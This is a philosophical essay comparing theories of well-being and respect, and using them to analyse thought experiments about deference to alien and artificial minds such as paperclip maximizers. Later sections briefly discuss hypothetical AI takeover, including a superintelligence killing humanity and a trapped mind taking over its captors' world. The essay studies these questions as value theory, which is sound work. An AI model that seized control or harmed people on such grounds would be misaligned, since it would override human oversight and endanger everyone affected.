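Stephen Darwall thinks respect and care respond to different things about a person. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall 2002), he describes caring for someone as wanting what is good for her, for her sake, and he defines a person's good as what someone who cared about her ought to want for her. Her good can differ from what she wants for herself. A man in a deep depression may prefer to stay in bed, even though he knows he would enjoy an evening with friends, because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. A friend who cares about him will want him to have the evening anyway.

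Respect, for Darwall, responds to a person's capacity to run her own life, and so to what she herself values. His example is a girl who won't eat broccoli. While she is a toddler, her refusal matters to her parents only as a sign of what is good for her, for instance that eating the broccoli will make her miserable. Once she is a competent adult, her will counts in its own right. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall, 2006), she returns to her parents' house in middle age, and they consider urging her to eat her broccoli. Darwall thinks this would be wrong even if it worked and left her better off on balance, because the main fault in paternalism is disrespect.

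Darwall uses the distinction to criticize preference utilitarianism. Early utilitarians such as Francis Hutcheson started from equal benevolence towards everyone and concluded that we should maximize happiness. Their successors replaced happiness with the satisfaction of preferences, but equal benevolence doesn't support that change, since a benevolent person wants what is good for people, which may not be what they prefer. Darwall suspects that preferences appeal to us because we think people are entitled to a say in matters that concern them. But respect for that entitlement is not something to maximize. Suppose seeing you interfere with one person would shock a bystander into leaving another person alone. There would be one interference either way, but Darwall thinks you would still have a reason not to be the one who interferes.

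Perhaps respect and care apply to different questions and never really conflict. This works well for the mathematician on the lawn. Respect for her determines whether to put up a fence, and care for her determines what to hope for once she is there, so the groundskeeper can leave the gate open and still hope she gets bored.

It works less well for help. Darwall writes that a person's values give other people reasons to *permit* her to pursue them, which is forbearance. If respect requires only that, then how to help should depend on care alone, and the groundskeeper should spend his free afternoon introducing her to people instead of drawing her map. Yet the friends who support Scanlon's artist help her with what she has chosen, knowing that she will be worse off for it.

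Suppose a drought threatens every lawn at Harvard. Nobody is interfering with the grass-counter, so respect has no bearing on what to hope for. Leaving aside any distress it would cause her, someone who had only care and respect in Darwall's sense would have no reason to hope the grass survives, and might hope that it dies and she goes back to mathematics. If some of us would hope it survives simply because she wants so much to count it, we have a kind of deference that is neither care nor respect in his sense.

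The division also assumes that the other person is an adult. Parents shape many of the values their child will later hold, so they are partly choosing what they will have to respect. They can't decide which values to encourage by respecting the child's eventual choices, because those choices depend on what they encourage now.

### The man who counts grass

If caring for someone means wanting what is good for her, we need to know whether a harmless but pointless end can give a person a good life. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls supposes that this is the man's nature and that there is no feasible way to change him. Retellings that make him a mathematician differ from the original in ways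 that affect whether his life counts as good.

Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for this man. He defines a person's good as successfully carrying out a rational plan of life, and any rational plan for this man will centre on grass. On his account, the case is so odd because of a psychological tendency he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the more complex the activity is. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, generally prefers chess. The principle explains why most people's plans include friendship, knowledge and art but not counting grass. But Rawls says his definition of a person's good would stand even if the principle were false. So on his view, counting grass is a poor life for most of us only because we would not enjoy it.

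We can test how far we agree with Rawls by changing one feature of his example at a time. Without the man's pleasure, we have the earlier case of the joyless mathematician, whose life looks wasted to many people. So some of the appeal of Rawls's verdict comes from the man's enjoyment rather than his success in getting what he wants.

Now suppose that he has the pleasure back and that doctors find a treatment. Afterwards he would enjoy other people's company exactly as much as he now enjoys grass, and would be as successful at making friends as he now is at counting. He would have no more pleasure than before and no more of what he wants. Someone who thinks the treatment would still make his life better must believe that friendship is good for him beyond giving him pleasure or what he wants. I expect most parents would want the treatment for their child, though they might also be thinking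 about who would look after the child in old age.

It is hard to keep such side issues out. Rawls suspects that a real grass-counter might be neurotic, and might count to avoid people after developing an early aversion to them. Readers who suspect the same will picture a lonely, frightened man even when told otherwise. Even allowing for this, a common reaction seems to be that the happy counter's life has something good in it but that he is missing a lot, which lies between Rawls's verdict and its opposite.

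### Lists and capabilities

On an objective-list view, he is missing things such as friendship and understanding. One argument for such views is the earlier point about writing a great novel, that wanting something is not what makes it worth having. Scanlon extends this point to informed desires. He imagines someone who would badly want to learn French if she fully appreciated how it would change her life. He says the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French make it worth her while to learn it, and the desire she would have adds nothing. If that is right in general, desires are often good guides to what benefits us, but they don't make it beneficial.

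Scanlon also describes a man whose seemingly devoted friends are artful deceivers. Desire theorists can handle this case as they handle the experience machine, since the man presumably wants real friends. Tolstoy's Ivan Ilych is harder for them to explain. On his deathbed, he is distressed because most of what he spent his years on now seems trivial to him, and he gave little time to what really deserved it. It seems more natural to say that he has found out what was worth wanting than to say, as desire theorists can, that he has become better informed about what he wants.

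Darwall proposes, more specifically, that the best human lives consist largely of activities in which people appreciate things of real worth, such as listening closely to a moving piece of music or bringing up a child. Both the appreciation and the worth matter. A parent who feels nothing for a wonderful child benefits less from parenthood, and Darwall would say that someone who takes deep satisfaction in something that does not merit it also benefits less.

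The *capabilities approach* is a related view in political philosophy. The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of their community. In his terms, a person's "functionings" are what she actually does and is, and her "capability" is the range of combinations of functionings open to her. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could have chosen to eat. Income is a poor measure of capability because a person who uses a wheelchair may need more money than others to get across town.

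Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed one in *Women and Human Development* (2000). It has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's surroundings. Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each. The mathematician could meet all ten thresholds and still spend her days on the lawn. A society that follows Nussbaum makes sure she is able to have friends but leaves the choice to her. This is a much weaker aim than wanting her to have friends, which may be why governments find it easier to adopt.

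### Wants that shrink to fit

Sen and Nussbaum both argue that preferences are a bad measure of how well people are doing because deprivation changes what people want. A person who has never had enough to eat, or has never known a woman who owned land, may stop wanting what she has no hope of getting. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. Sen often cited a 1944 survey by health researchers in Singur, near Calcutta. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, so allocating medical care by these reports would have favored the men even though the widows were more deprived.

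In the notation used earlier, deprivation can lead someone to want less, which raises s_i, the degree to which her ends come about, while g_i, the good she attains, stays low. A ruler who wanted only to raise the sum of satisfied ends could therefore teach the poor to want less, and would have no reason to feed them instead if teaching were cheaper. Most people think this would fail to address what was wrong in the first place.

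Someone who defers to ends can reply that the widows would have wanted better health if they had known it was possible, and that we should defer to such informed wishes, much as Harsanyi proposed. This reply works in many real cases, but not when people would lack the desire even if they were informed. Peter Singer, for decades the best-known preference utilitarian, accepted in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* that preferences alone cannot account for our obligations to future people. We might wreck the forests and also arrange things so that our descendants never want forests, even after reading all about them. They would then have no complaint against us based on their preferences, but it is hard to believe that this excuses us. The same argument applies to anyone who can decide what a new mind will want.

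Still, wanting less than before is not always a loss. A retired dancer who comes to love teaching has adapted her preferences to her physical limits, and few of us would see her contentment as a problem. To distinguish her from the widows, we need some idea of which things matter and whether she still has enough of them. The argument from adaptive preferences therefore relies on at least a partial list of goods, and is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects such lists. It also applies only awkwardly to a mind that has wanted nothing but paperclips from the start, since hardship did not cause its lack of other desires.

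### Whose list?

Critics object that such lists are parochial. The people who write them tend to be educated, sociable and fond of books, and their lists reflect those tastes. The philosopher James Griffin complained that objective accounts seem to prescribe the same goods for everyone. The problem is worse for nonhuman minds. Harsanyi pointed out that friendship might mean nothing to creatures that were solitary by nature.

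Scanlon replies to Griffin that any sensible list of goods leaves room for variety. People have different needs and take pleasure in different things. They also adopt different worthwhile aims, so success benefits each of them differently. A shy person and a gregarious one can both live well according to the same list. This reply helps with variety among humans, but not much with a creature that has no use for anything on the list.

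Nussbaum has extended her approach to other animals by giving each species its own list of capabilities, so that a tiger's life is not judged worse for lacking the herd that an elephant needs for a good life. But this requires us to infer what is good for a creature from what is characteristic of its kind, which brings back the unwelcome result that making paperclips is good for a paperclip maximizer.

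One could instead make the list more abstract and say, for example, that it is good for any mind to exercise complex abilities or to understand things. But a paperclip maximizer might do very well by this standard, since turning a galaxy into paperclips requires understanding a great deal of physics. If we add that the understanding must serve some worthwhile purpose, or that the mind must share it with someone it cares about, the maximizer fails, but the list again reflects a recognizably human idea of a good life.

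A defender of lists might accept that her list comes from human beings but deny that this is a defect. Caring about an alien means wanting good things for it, and she can only judge what is good by her own values. She need not want it to have human pleasures. She can hope that an intelligent octopus gets whatever corresponds to curiosity and company in its life, while admitting that she may have trouble recognizing it. Darwall goes further and suggests that if we can sensibly care about a species or a natural place for its own sake, then it has a welfare, even though it has no desires. Judgements about the welfare of a canyon seem to depend almost entirely on human values, since it has no desires we could check them against.

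Only someone willing to say that her concern partly expresses her own values can use this defence. That isn't a problem when the question is what *human* values contain, though an alien who is the object of her concern might see it as one.

### Does the list license force?

The other common objection to lists is that they invite paternalism. If friendship is good for the mathematician whether she wants it or not, it might seem that we should keep her off the lawns and make her join a choir so that she finds friends.

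A demanding view of the good life is compatible with a strict ban on paternalism, and Darwall's account of respect gives a reason for the ban. Nussbaum protects choice within her list by making capability, rather than functioning, the aim of policy for adults. She makes an exception for children, whom a state may require to go to school.

Another reply is that forcing a good on people often fails to give it to them. Scanlon describes a misanthrope who cares nothing for friends although other people are devoted to him. He may get practical help from them, but he doesn't get what is valuable in friendship itself, because he has no friendship with anyone. Forcing him to go to dinner every week wouldn't make him care about the people there.

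This reply is weaker than it looks. Some goods, such as vaccination, don't depend on the patient's attitude. Where a good does depend on what someone wants, the reply rules out only forcing it on them, and we could change what they want instead. If a drug in the misanthrope's coffee made him love his friends, he would have real friendships from then on, and could no longer say that we had given him something he didn't value. Many people would find the drug worse than the dinners. To explain why, they would have to appeal to something like Darwall's respect, because if they cared only about which goods he attains, they would have to count the drug as a success.

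### Goods that must also be wanted

The example of the misanthrope at dinner suggests that a good has to connect with the person who gets it. On *hybrid* views, something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and the person wants or enjoys it. Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* describes these views as an attempt to combine what opposing theories get right. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists several versions, including Robert Adams's view that well-being consists in enjoying what is excellent and Richard Kraut's view that it consists in loving things worth loving.

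Scanlon's view is close to a hybrid. He holds that success in a person's main ends makes her life better, provided that those ends are worth pursuing. Nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, so it matters which worthwhile ends she has adopted. Requiring ends to be worth pursuing also means that we can't improve our lives just by adopting lots of trivially easy aims, since being easy to achieve is not normally a good reason to adopt an aim. Scanlon's view is not a pure hybrid, because he thinks pleasure can benefit people who never aimed at it.

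To see how a hybrid theory ranks lives, suppose a single activity fills the mathematician's life and gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much she wants it and one for how worthwhile it is. The simplest hybrid theory multiplies the scores, so the benefit is zero if either score is zero. The first two rows use the invented numbers from the earlier comparison between the lonely counter and the reluctant mathematician behind the fence, and the third is a new option.

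| What she spends her life doing | How much she wants it | How worthwhile it is | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting lawns alone | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Proving theorems behind the fence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Surveying wild meadows with a botanist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Counting lawns ranks first by what she wants, and proving theorems ranks first by worth, but the hybrid ranks the meadows first. No weighted sum of the two scores would do that. If a is the weight on what she wants and b the weight on worth, the meadows beat the theorems only if a is greater than b, and beat the lawns only if b is more than 1.25 times a. These conditions can't both hold, so a person who accepts the hybrid is not just averaging the two pure views.

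The fence raises the mathematician's well-being from 0.1 to 0.9 on the objective list theory, but lowers it from 0.10 to 0.09 on the hybrid theory. On the hybrid theory, then, even somebody who cared only about her well-being would have no reason to put up the fence, though they would have a reason to introduce her to the botanist.

Brad Hooker is among the critics of the requirement that both conditions hold. A hot bath is not much of an achievement, yet it surely does a tired person some good. It also seems harsh to say that Rawls's happy grass-counter gets nothing from his happiness. A hybrid theorist can answer that enjoyment is itself worthwhile, so the bath and the counting are modestly good for the people who enjoy them. Another question is whether the second condition is wanting or enjoying. The depressed man who stays in bed does not want an evening with his friends but would enjoy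 it. The evening would do him no good if wanting is required, but his friends are right to keep inviting him if enjoying is enough.

The strict hybrid implies that nothing would benefit a mind that wants only paperclips and enjoys nothing. Paperclips are not worthwhile, and the mind does not want or enjoy worthwhile things such as friendship. To benefit it, someone would first have to change what it wants. Deference would count against doing so, as would respect if the mind is a competent agent.

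## Thought experiments about alien and artificial minds

Nobody has met a mind that wants only paperclips, so we can't observe how people treat one. Philosophers and AI theorists have invented such minds, along with humans serving ants and ambitious plans for fish, and have reported how they would act towards them. An invented case can work rather like an experiment, in which the author holds most things fixed, changes one, and checks whether the verdict changes. In practice, authors often change two or three things at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a verdict comes from deference, concern for goods, or something else, such as a dislike of war.

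### People who like paperclips

Carlsmith's main case is set in a liberal society much like ours, where a sect of people who like paperclips appeared in the 1960s. They are kind and law-abiding, and the main thing they want to do with their own money is make paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their backyards and garages, and the richer ones own warehouses. Their neighbours include a stamp collector, a Mormon, and a man who watches bad television while drunk. Carlsmith thinks a liberal should leave all of these people alone, and that resenting the stacks would be a meddling preference.

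Carlsmith then changes how much the sect owns. Its members are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than everybody else. They grow rich through honest trades that also enrich others, and analysts expect them to hold more power within a few decades than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they will never turn on anyone. Everybody else keeps a secure plot, very large by today's standards, to use as they like. But the sect turns most of the reachable universe (roughly twenty billion galaxies, a figure Carlsmith takes from Toby Ord) into paperclips. He calls this "a catastrophic waste of potential."

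The sect wants the same thing and breaks no rules in either case, so a principle of respecting other people's property can't explain why the verdict changes. It changes because the galaxies could instead have contained "joy and understanding and beauty and love", which Carlsmith much prefers.

This looks like concern for goods, though nobody in the second case lacks any. Everyone alive has an ample plot, and the people who might have lived in the galaxies never exist. Someone who regrets the loss must either count the goods of people who could have existed, or think that a universe with more joy in it is better without being better for anyone. A person who only added up satisfied ends would also regret the paperclips, because twenty billion galaxies could hold an enormous number of minds that get what they want. To separate concern for goods from concern for satisfied ends, suppose the sect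 fills the galaxies with new minds that want only to be near a paperclip, feel nothing about it, and always have one nearby. The sum of satisfied ends is now enormous, so anyone who still thinks the galaxies are wasted is judging by goods. Carlsmith doesn't discuss this variant, though the list of things he prefers suggests what he would say.

He doesn't think the waste would justify force. He distinguishes defending yourself against aggressors, becoming an aggressor yourself, and competing with people who want different things while everyone follows the rules. He treats the dispute over the galaxies as competition, like a race between two countries to settle uninhabited land, so he would try to get there first but wouldn't raid the warehouses. His verdicts are consistent because he respects what people already own and applies his concern for what is good to what nobody owns yet.

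Neither case tests assistance, since the sect never asks for help. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes what full assistance would involve. It defines a cosmopolitan agent as one that uses some of its resources for things it will never see and things it actively dislikes, simply because someone else likes them. Such an agent would give the sect some galaxies even if it found paperclips ugly. Carlsmith recommends helping when it takes few resources, and it is unclear whether giving away one galaxy out of twenty billion meets that condition.

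Carlsmith's third case adapts an example that Yudkowsky gave the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens whose society included something like factory farming, and encouraged him to take over their world and improve it. Carlsmith replaces the farms with paperclip factories. His aliens are peaceful and don't suffer, but they aren't very happy either, and they devote all their resources to paperclips. Carlsmith finds it "very plausible" that Fridman should mostly leave them alone, perhaps escaping to another planet, even though he likes fun far more than paperclips.

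This case tests forbearance better than the sect does, because the planet has no victims and the aliens' lives have little good in them. In the earlier notation, s_i is high for every alien and g_i is low. Someone moved only by concern for goods would convert the factories. But a person could leave the planet alone because they oppose conquest, without caring whether the aliens get their paperclips. If Fridman had already left and then learned that a flood was about to wash the factories away, turning back would be evidence of the stronger form of deference. We can't tell from Carlsmith's verdict whether he would.

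Readers of Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* raised other problems. One reader, oligo, noticed that picturing the sect meant picturing rival schools of paperclip design, heroes of the movement, and members who still cared about friends and sex. Most people count some of those things as good, so they can think the members have decent lives without seeing any value in paperclips. Tolerating the sect is therefore weak evidence that we would tolerate a mind with nothing but paperclips in its life. Oligo also expected the enthusiasm to fade over the generations, as human enthusiasms do. Another reader, Q Home, wondered how freely people had consented to the trades if everyone could see where they were leading and the other groups objected. Anyone who shares that suspicion might condemn the sect's takeover as unfair without minding the waste.

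### Fish, cows and friendship

In 2023, in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano and Soares argued about creatures that can't look after themselves. Christiano claimed that humans care about the preferences of the weak agents they meet, "not much, just a little bit". If people valued cows only for their looks, he argued, they could replace them with better cow-shaped objects. He thinks we want the actual cows to get what they want, and that we would avoid doing things to them that they would find perverse if they understood. People do kill cows, but in his view only when killing them serves some other goal. He guessed that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist.

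The case of the cow-shaped objects rules out a purely aesthetic interest in cows. It doesn't separate respecting a cow's ends from promoting its good, because the things a cow wants, such as grass, company and freedom from pain, are also good for it.

Soares would rather spend five dollars on leading fish to friendship than on satisfying their preferences. The two options have the same price and recipients, and differ only in the kind of help. In a second version, humans meet a young alien species and can fulfil its desires, leave it alone to mature, or influence its development by teaching it friendship. Soares guessed that we would teach it friendship. He concluded that human kindness comes mixed with a wish to "thumb the scales", and that even a small regard for other creatures' preferences may lose out to a similar outcome that we like better.

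His answer shows that caring a little about something may not lead to spending a little on it. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by aD + bG, where D is the sum of satisfied ends and G the sum of goods, and each dollar can raise either sum by one unit. If a is 1 and b is 2, every dollar should go to goods. This person gives other minds' ends a third of the total weight but spends nothing on them. Christiano's estimate of more than a millionth therefore depends on a different account of how values combine. He suggested one in which a mind is like an economy of smaller agents, some of them kind. If each agent has its own budget, the kind ones can spend theirs on fish as they are, even if the others would rather improve them.

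Christiano replied that ordinary people consult the creatures they are trying to help. If the creatures really disliked the proposed help, most people would try something else. He imagined two members of a weaker species talking before humans arrive. One hopes the humans will leave them a tiny share of the universe and let them live their lives. The other expects the humans to have strong opinions about how the species' society should look, and thinks the resulting changes would be about as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second speaker might be right about some utilitarians but was wrong about most people, who respect autonomy without needing a theory of it.

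Soares described a less violent failure. Creatures often have inconsistent preferences, so they might agree to every step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He pointed out that teenagers often have bad philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Someone who set out to satisfy a baby's preferences might keep it from growing up. A helper therefore has to decide which of a creature's preferences count. Soares suspected that a human trying to work out what fish would want if they knew more would be tempted to steer the answer towards friendship.

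Another participant asked why the worst case wasn't just leaving the aliens alone. People who are afraid of ruining aliens by giving them power can decide not to give them any. Vladimir Nesov similarly proposed strict non-intervention as a first approximation, treating a creature and its surroundings as a closed system and letting it run. This answers Soares's worry but rules out helping a creature that needs it, such as a fish in a drying pond.

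Carlsmith disagrees with Soares and rejects the plan to teach aliens friendship. They may disagree less than it seems, because "teaching" can mean two things. Telling aliens about friendship and letting them decide whether to value it is persuasion, which even Mill encouraged. Shaping their development so that they can't help valuing friendship is closer to putting the drug in the misanthrope's coffee. The fish, however, have no view about friendship to override, which makes them more like Darwall's toddler than his middle-aged daughter. People may feel free to improve a fish while still deferring to any creature that could argue back.

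### Whether deference survives reflection

Oliver Habryka made a different objection to Christiano. He expected that caring about weak agents' preferences would no longer seem like a single coherent idea once people had thought much harder and become much more powerful. He compared it to the wish for a continuous stream of consciousness. If people could copy themselves and edit their memories, that wish would split into several, and they might disagree about which to keep. Terms such as "agent", "existing" and "preference" might turn out to be just as confused. In the same thread, he imagined a pre-modern person shocked that future people do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. We don't feel harsh for neglecting the spirits, because we no longer think in those terms.

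His argument is roughly this:

1. People now give weight to the preferences of weak creatures that happen to exist.
2. With enough reflection, they would find the concepts behind this attitude confused, or would find it arbitrary to favor creatures that happen to exist over creatures that could exist.
3. What replaced the attitude would depend on each person's starting point, so different people would end up in different places.
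4. Therefore we can't infer from people's present deference that their values would include it after reflection.

Christiano took Habryka to be predicting that humans would eventually want to destroy the existing creatures and replace them with something better. Habryka answered that he was mainly expressing uncertainty about where he would end up, although he thought it pretty likely that he would stop giving special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022. Christiano doubted that humans would discard 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had more time to think. He also pointed out that this had become a claim about human nature that most people would find surprising.

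Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Christiano about most people but made an exception for himself. He could imagine deciding, after long reflection, that the resources keeping him alive had better uses, and he would accept that decision now. He wouldn't make the same decision for people who wanted to go on living. He cares about whether the person would agree, which is a form of deference.

The second step is weaker than it looks. One commenter liked chickens, wished them well, and would have spent a large fraction of their money to end factory farming, yet wouldn't have minded a future with no chickens in it. These views are consistent because deference is a response to what someone wants, and a chicken that doesn't exist doesn't want anything. The charge of arbitrariness applies to someone who wants to maximize D and has to explain why new minds don't count, but not to someone who leaves existing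 creatures alone because they want to be left alone.

The third step matters less in some cases. A reply to Habryka pointed out that some options are good on most readings of what fish want. People might disagree about whether to give fish pleasure or ensure they go on existing, but a clean ocean full of food would serve both goals. This helps least with the choice Soares described, where different readings of the fish's preferences support different options.

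Nobody has observed a person who has reflected for as long as Habryka imagined, so the argument can only make us less confident. It should also make us less confident about concern for other minds' good, because if "what a rat wants" is too vague to survive a thousand years of thought, "what is good for a rat" probably is too.

Wei Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, argued that given this kind of uncertainty, humans should keep as much of the universe as they can until they work out what is right, since they could always give some of it to other minds later. Carlsmith replied that a small group of programmers could use the same reasoning to justify keeping power from the rest of humanity.

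### Aliens who eat their children

Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide*, a science fiction novella, partly to illustrate some points about metaethics. The opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, describes a future in which AI never worked but humans reached the stars anyway and soon meet another species. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, calls the aliens' civilization peaceful, scientific and "undeniably moral", and adds that it depends on eating babies. The babies are conscious and suffer. Watts noticed that the human crew has much more trouble explaining what is wrong with this than one might expect. The crew members look for a way to save the babies while preserving the aliens' culture, and eventually choose force.

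Yudkowsky gives the aliens every quality that might earn them respect, including sincerity and a willingness to cooperate, but makes their central end horrible. The verdict supports a limit on deference that almost everybody already accepts. As Carlsmith points out, the babies have boundaries too, and the humans cross one boundary to protect another. They would have had no such reason to interfere with a species that spent its time making paperclips. So the case resembles the sadists more than the grass-counter.

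The commenter tailcalled suggested that the two species could live in peace if the humans cared about the abuse of human children but not about the abuse of alien ones. This would treat the objection to eating babies as one more meddling preference. Most people could probably learn not to mind what their neighbours do with stamps, but few would want to learn not to mind the eating of babies. They must be distinguishing between meddling preferences by their content, and a rule of leaving others alone gives them no basis for doing so.

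The second half of the novella is a better test of paternalism. A third species arrives that is far more powerful than humanity. It can't bear suffering and intends to alter humans so that they no longer feel pain. The humans are in the position of the fish. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity submits to the change. In the "True Ending", the crew blows up a star to cut the aliens' route to the other human worlds. Many lives are lost, but humanity stays as it is.

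The titles suggest which ending Yudkowsky preferred, but many readers disagreed. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a fan wiki page, lists a preference for the Normal Ending among the most common reactions to the story. Those readers may think that a painless life is better for people, which would be concern for goods, or they may have preferred the ending in which fewer people die. A preference for the True Ending is just as ambiguous. A reader could approve of it because humans don't want to change, or because courage and sympathy are good for people and might disappear along with pain. The two endings differ in how many people die, how much they suffer and whether they get a say, so a preference for either ending doesn't show which of these the reader cared about.

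### Humans who serve ants

The humans in the novella understand what the powerful aliens are offering and can refuse it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines a weaker party that can't understand the offer. He wrote the chapter for people who hope to direct an AI whose intelligence exceeds ours as ours exceeds an ant's. Most of it is seven short memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow managed to direct. These humans defer to what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. Conitzer explicitly excludes humans who look after ants according to a human idea of what is good for them. The memoirs differ in how much freedom the humans have.

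| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | The humans never study disease, and colonies collapse |
| 2 | Anything, with a feeling of satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| 3 | The familiar tasks, with spare time for study | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing new about it |
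| 4 | Study, and tell the ants what they learn | They can't explain infection, and the ants die |
| 5 | Act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognize | They turn infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| 6 | Anything that leaves anthills and other sacred things unchanged | They expand through the galaxy to protect the ants, who must stay on Earth |
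| 7 | Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council decides that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light |

The fungus case shows that following ants' instructions, or sticking to methods they recognize, is bad for them, but not that deferring to their ends is. Harsanyi's patient with pneumonia wants to recover, and a doctor can serve that end with a medicine the patient has never heard of. If ants want anything, they presumably want their colonies to survive, and an antifungal would serve that end even though no ant could understand it. So someone who defers to the ants' ends has a good reason to spray the antifungal.

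The seventh memoir poses a harder problem. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has concluded, with some dissent, that ants would like time to pass more slowly for a few of them, so that they could see other colonies develop at high speed. But ants have no end that this would serve or frustrate. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what they would want, because ants that could understand relativity would be very different creatures. If the Council gave up and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, he says, that decision would come more from its own view of what is good for ants than from anything the ants want. In the notation, s_i is undefined for such an option, so a Council that insists on ranking it can only use g_i.

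The Council could also decline to build the spaceships. This forbearance requires no theory about the good of ants, but it would not express the ants' wishes either, since they no more prefer staying on Earth at normal speed than leaving it. A person with strong deference and little confidence about what is good for others would probably choose it, while someone with weak deference and more confidence would probably build the spaceships.

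Conitzer's case involves a very large gap in understanding, and he accepts that many people who worry about AI have a smaller one in mind. With a smaller gap, the weaker party could learn enough to give an opinion. How far we can defer to a creature therefore depends on how much it can understand as well as on how much we respect it. The fish in Soares's example may already understand too little about friendship to give an opinion we could defer to.

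### Whether everyone would be horrified

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmopolitan value*, considers people who think that AIs should be free to build whatever civilization they like. These people have learned from history that humans repeatedly found strangers' customs repugnant and later discovered that the strangers had valuable things of their own. They suspect that anyone who objects to an AI civilization hasn't learned this lesson. Yudkowsky replies that AI theorists like him have learned it and would be happy with a galaxy of non-organic beings who enjoyed their daily lives in ways no human could understand. But a paperclip maximizer wouldn't build such a galaxy. He predicts that anybody who really understood what was going on inside its universe would be as horrified as he is, so he sees the disagreement as "a difference of empirical predictions" between people who share the same values.

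Some of the disagreement is about facts. For example, Arun, a computer scientist in *Let's make paperclips!*, thinks a world devoted to paperclips might be surprisingly rich, just as evolution selected only for reproduction but still produced music. Such a world would need vast amounts of steel, and therefore mining, energy, space travel and much science, and perhaps also play and art to keep its inventors creative. If its machines ran different software, some would learn to cooperate, and something like friendship might follow. Without a central authority to enforce the goal, machines that copied themselves a little more and made slightly fewer paperclips would gradually take over, until paperclip making was a leftover habit. Even under a central authority, rogue machines might survive as cancers and viruses do.

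Arun grants that all this would be catastrophic for humanity. He defends the resulting world by pointing to the science and friendship it might contain, and never suggests that the paperclips themselves would make it good. So he and Yudkowsky judge that world by roughly the same standard but disagree about what would be in it.

The disagreement is different with a person who defers. If we describe the universe to her in full, with its trillions of paperclips and no friendship, pleasure or curiosity, we tell her nothing she hadn't already assumed. She may still think it counts for something that the maximizer got exactly what it wanted, and more facts about the paperclips need not change her mind. She might also be horrified that the maximizer killed everyone on the way, but then she and Yudkowsky have reacted to different things.

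Yudkowsky can reply with a theory of value he describes, on which a cosmopolitan outlook covers what humans would come to value if they knew more and thought longer. On that theory, his claim is still a prediction, but about how this woman's values would change as well as what the universe would contain. Habryka's doubts apply to this prediction, because people who start from different places may reflect for a long time without all ending up horrified.

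In 2025 the If Anyone Builds It site also called the futures that a hastily built superintelligence would produce horrifying from a cosmopolitan perspective, "not just from a parochial human standpoint". It illustrated the point with a parable about puppet shows, which Soares wrote to answer people who hope that an AI with complicated goals would create something of value. The shows are complex, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch them.

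When the parable first appeared, Christiano thought much of its force came from the killing and from how silly the AI's drives sounded. We can test this by imagining that the AI builds the same shows in a region of space where nothing lives or ever would. It still has no feelings and no audience. The horror should mostly disappear, since nobody has come to harm. Many people would presumably still feel some regret that so much matter went into so little, and they would have to explain it in the same ways as Carlsmith's regret about the galaxies.

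If the AI's success matters morally, it counts against this regret. Whether it matters depends partly on whether an unfeeling machine can be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Carlsmith describes himself as unusually open to respecting agents that aren't conscious. He doubts that our present idea of consciousness can bear the moral weight people put on it, and he imagines aliens who would dismiss humans because our minds lacked some feature of theirs. Someone who agrees with him has to weigh the AI's satisfied drives against the emptiness of its galaxies, while someone who thinks only feeling minds matter would not count those drives at all. The two could disagree about the parable even if they gave a conscious mind's ends the same weight.

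In a further variation, the AI has feelings again and takes intense pleasure in every show. A hedonist should be delighted with this universe, so anyone still disappointed must care about other goods, such as friendship or understanding, or simply find the shows ugly.

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the site that a diverse future civilization, with proper guardrails, might one day want to include aliens that don't value variety or sentience at all, since such minds could add "something unique and interesting to the world". In practice this is close to letting Carlsmith's hobbyists keep their backyards. But Yudkowsky and Soares justify it by what these minds would add to the world, while a person who defers would also mention that the minds would get what they want.

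### The limits of invented cases

Most of these verdicts come from the people who invented the cases and a few commenters on forums where they were already well known. The inventors also had positions to defend, and each reported the intuition that suited his argument. Soares wanted to show that caring about others in the human way is a narrow target that an AI would probably miss. Christiano thought that a small amount of kindness might be fairly common among minds. Carlsmith wanted to remind AI theorists of liberal tolerance. They were probably sincere, but when Soares guesses that humans would teach aliens friendship, he is predicting the behavior of billions of people largely from his own reaction and those of people he knows. Of these cases, only the novella reached a wide audience, and many of its readers preferred the other ending to the one its author called the true one.

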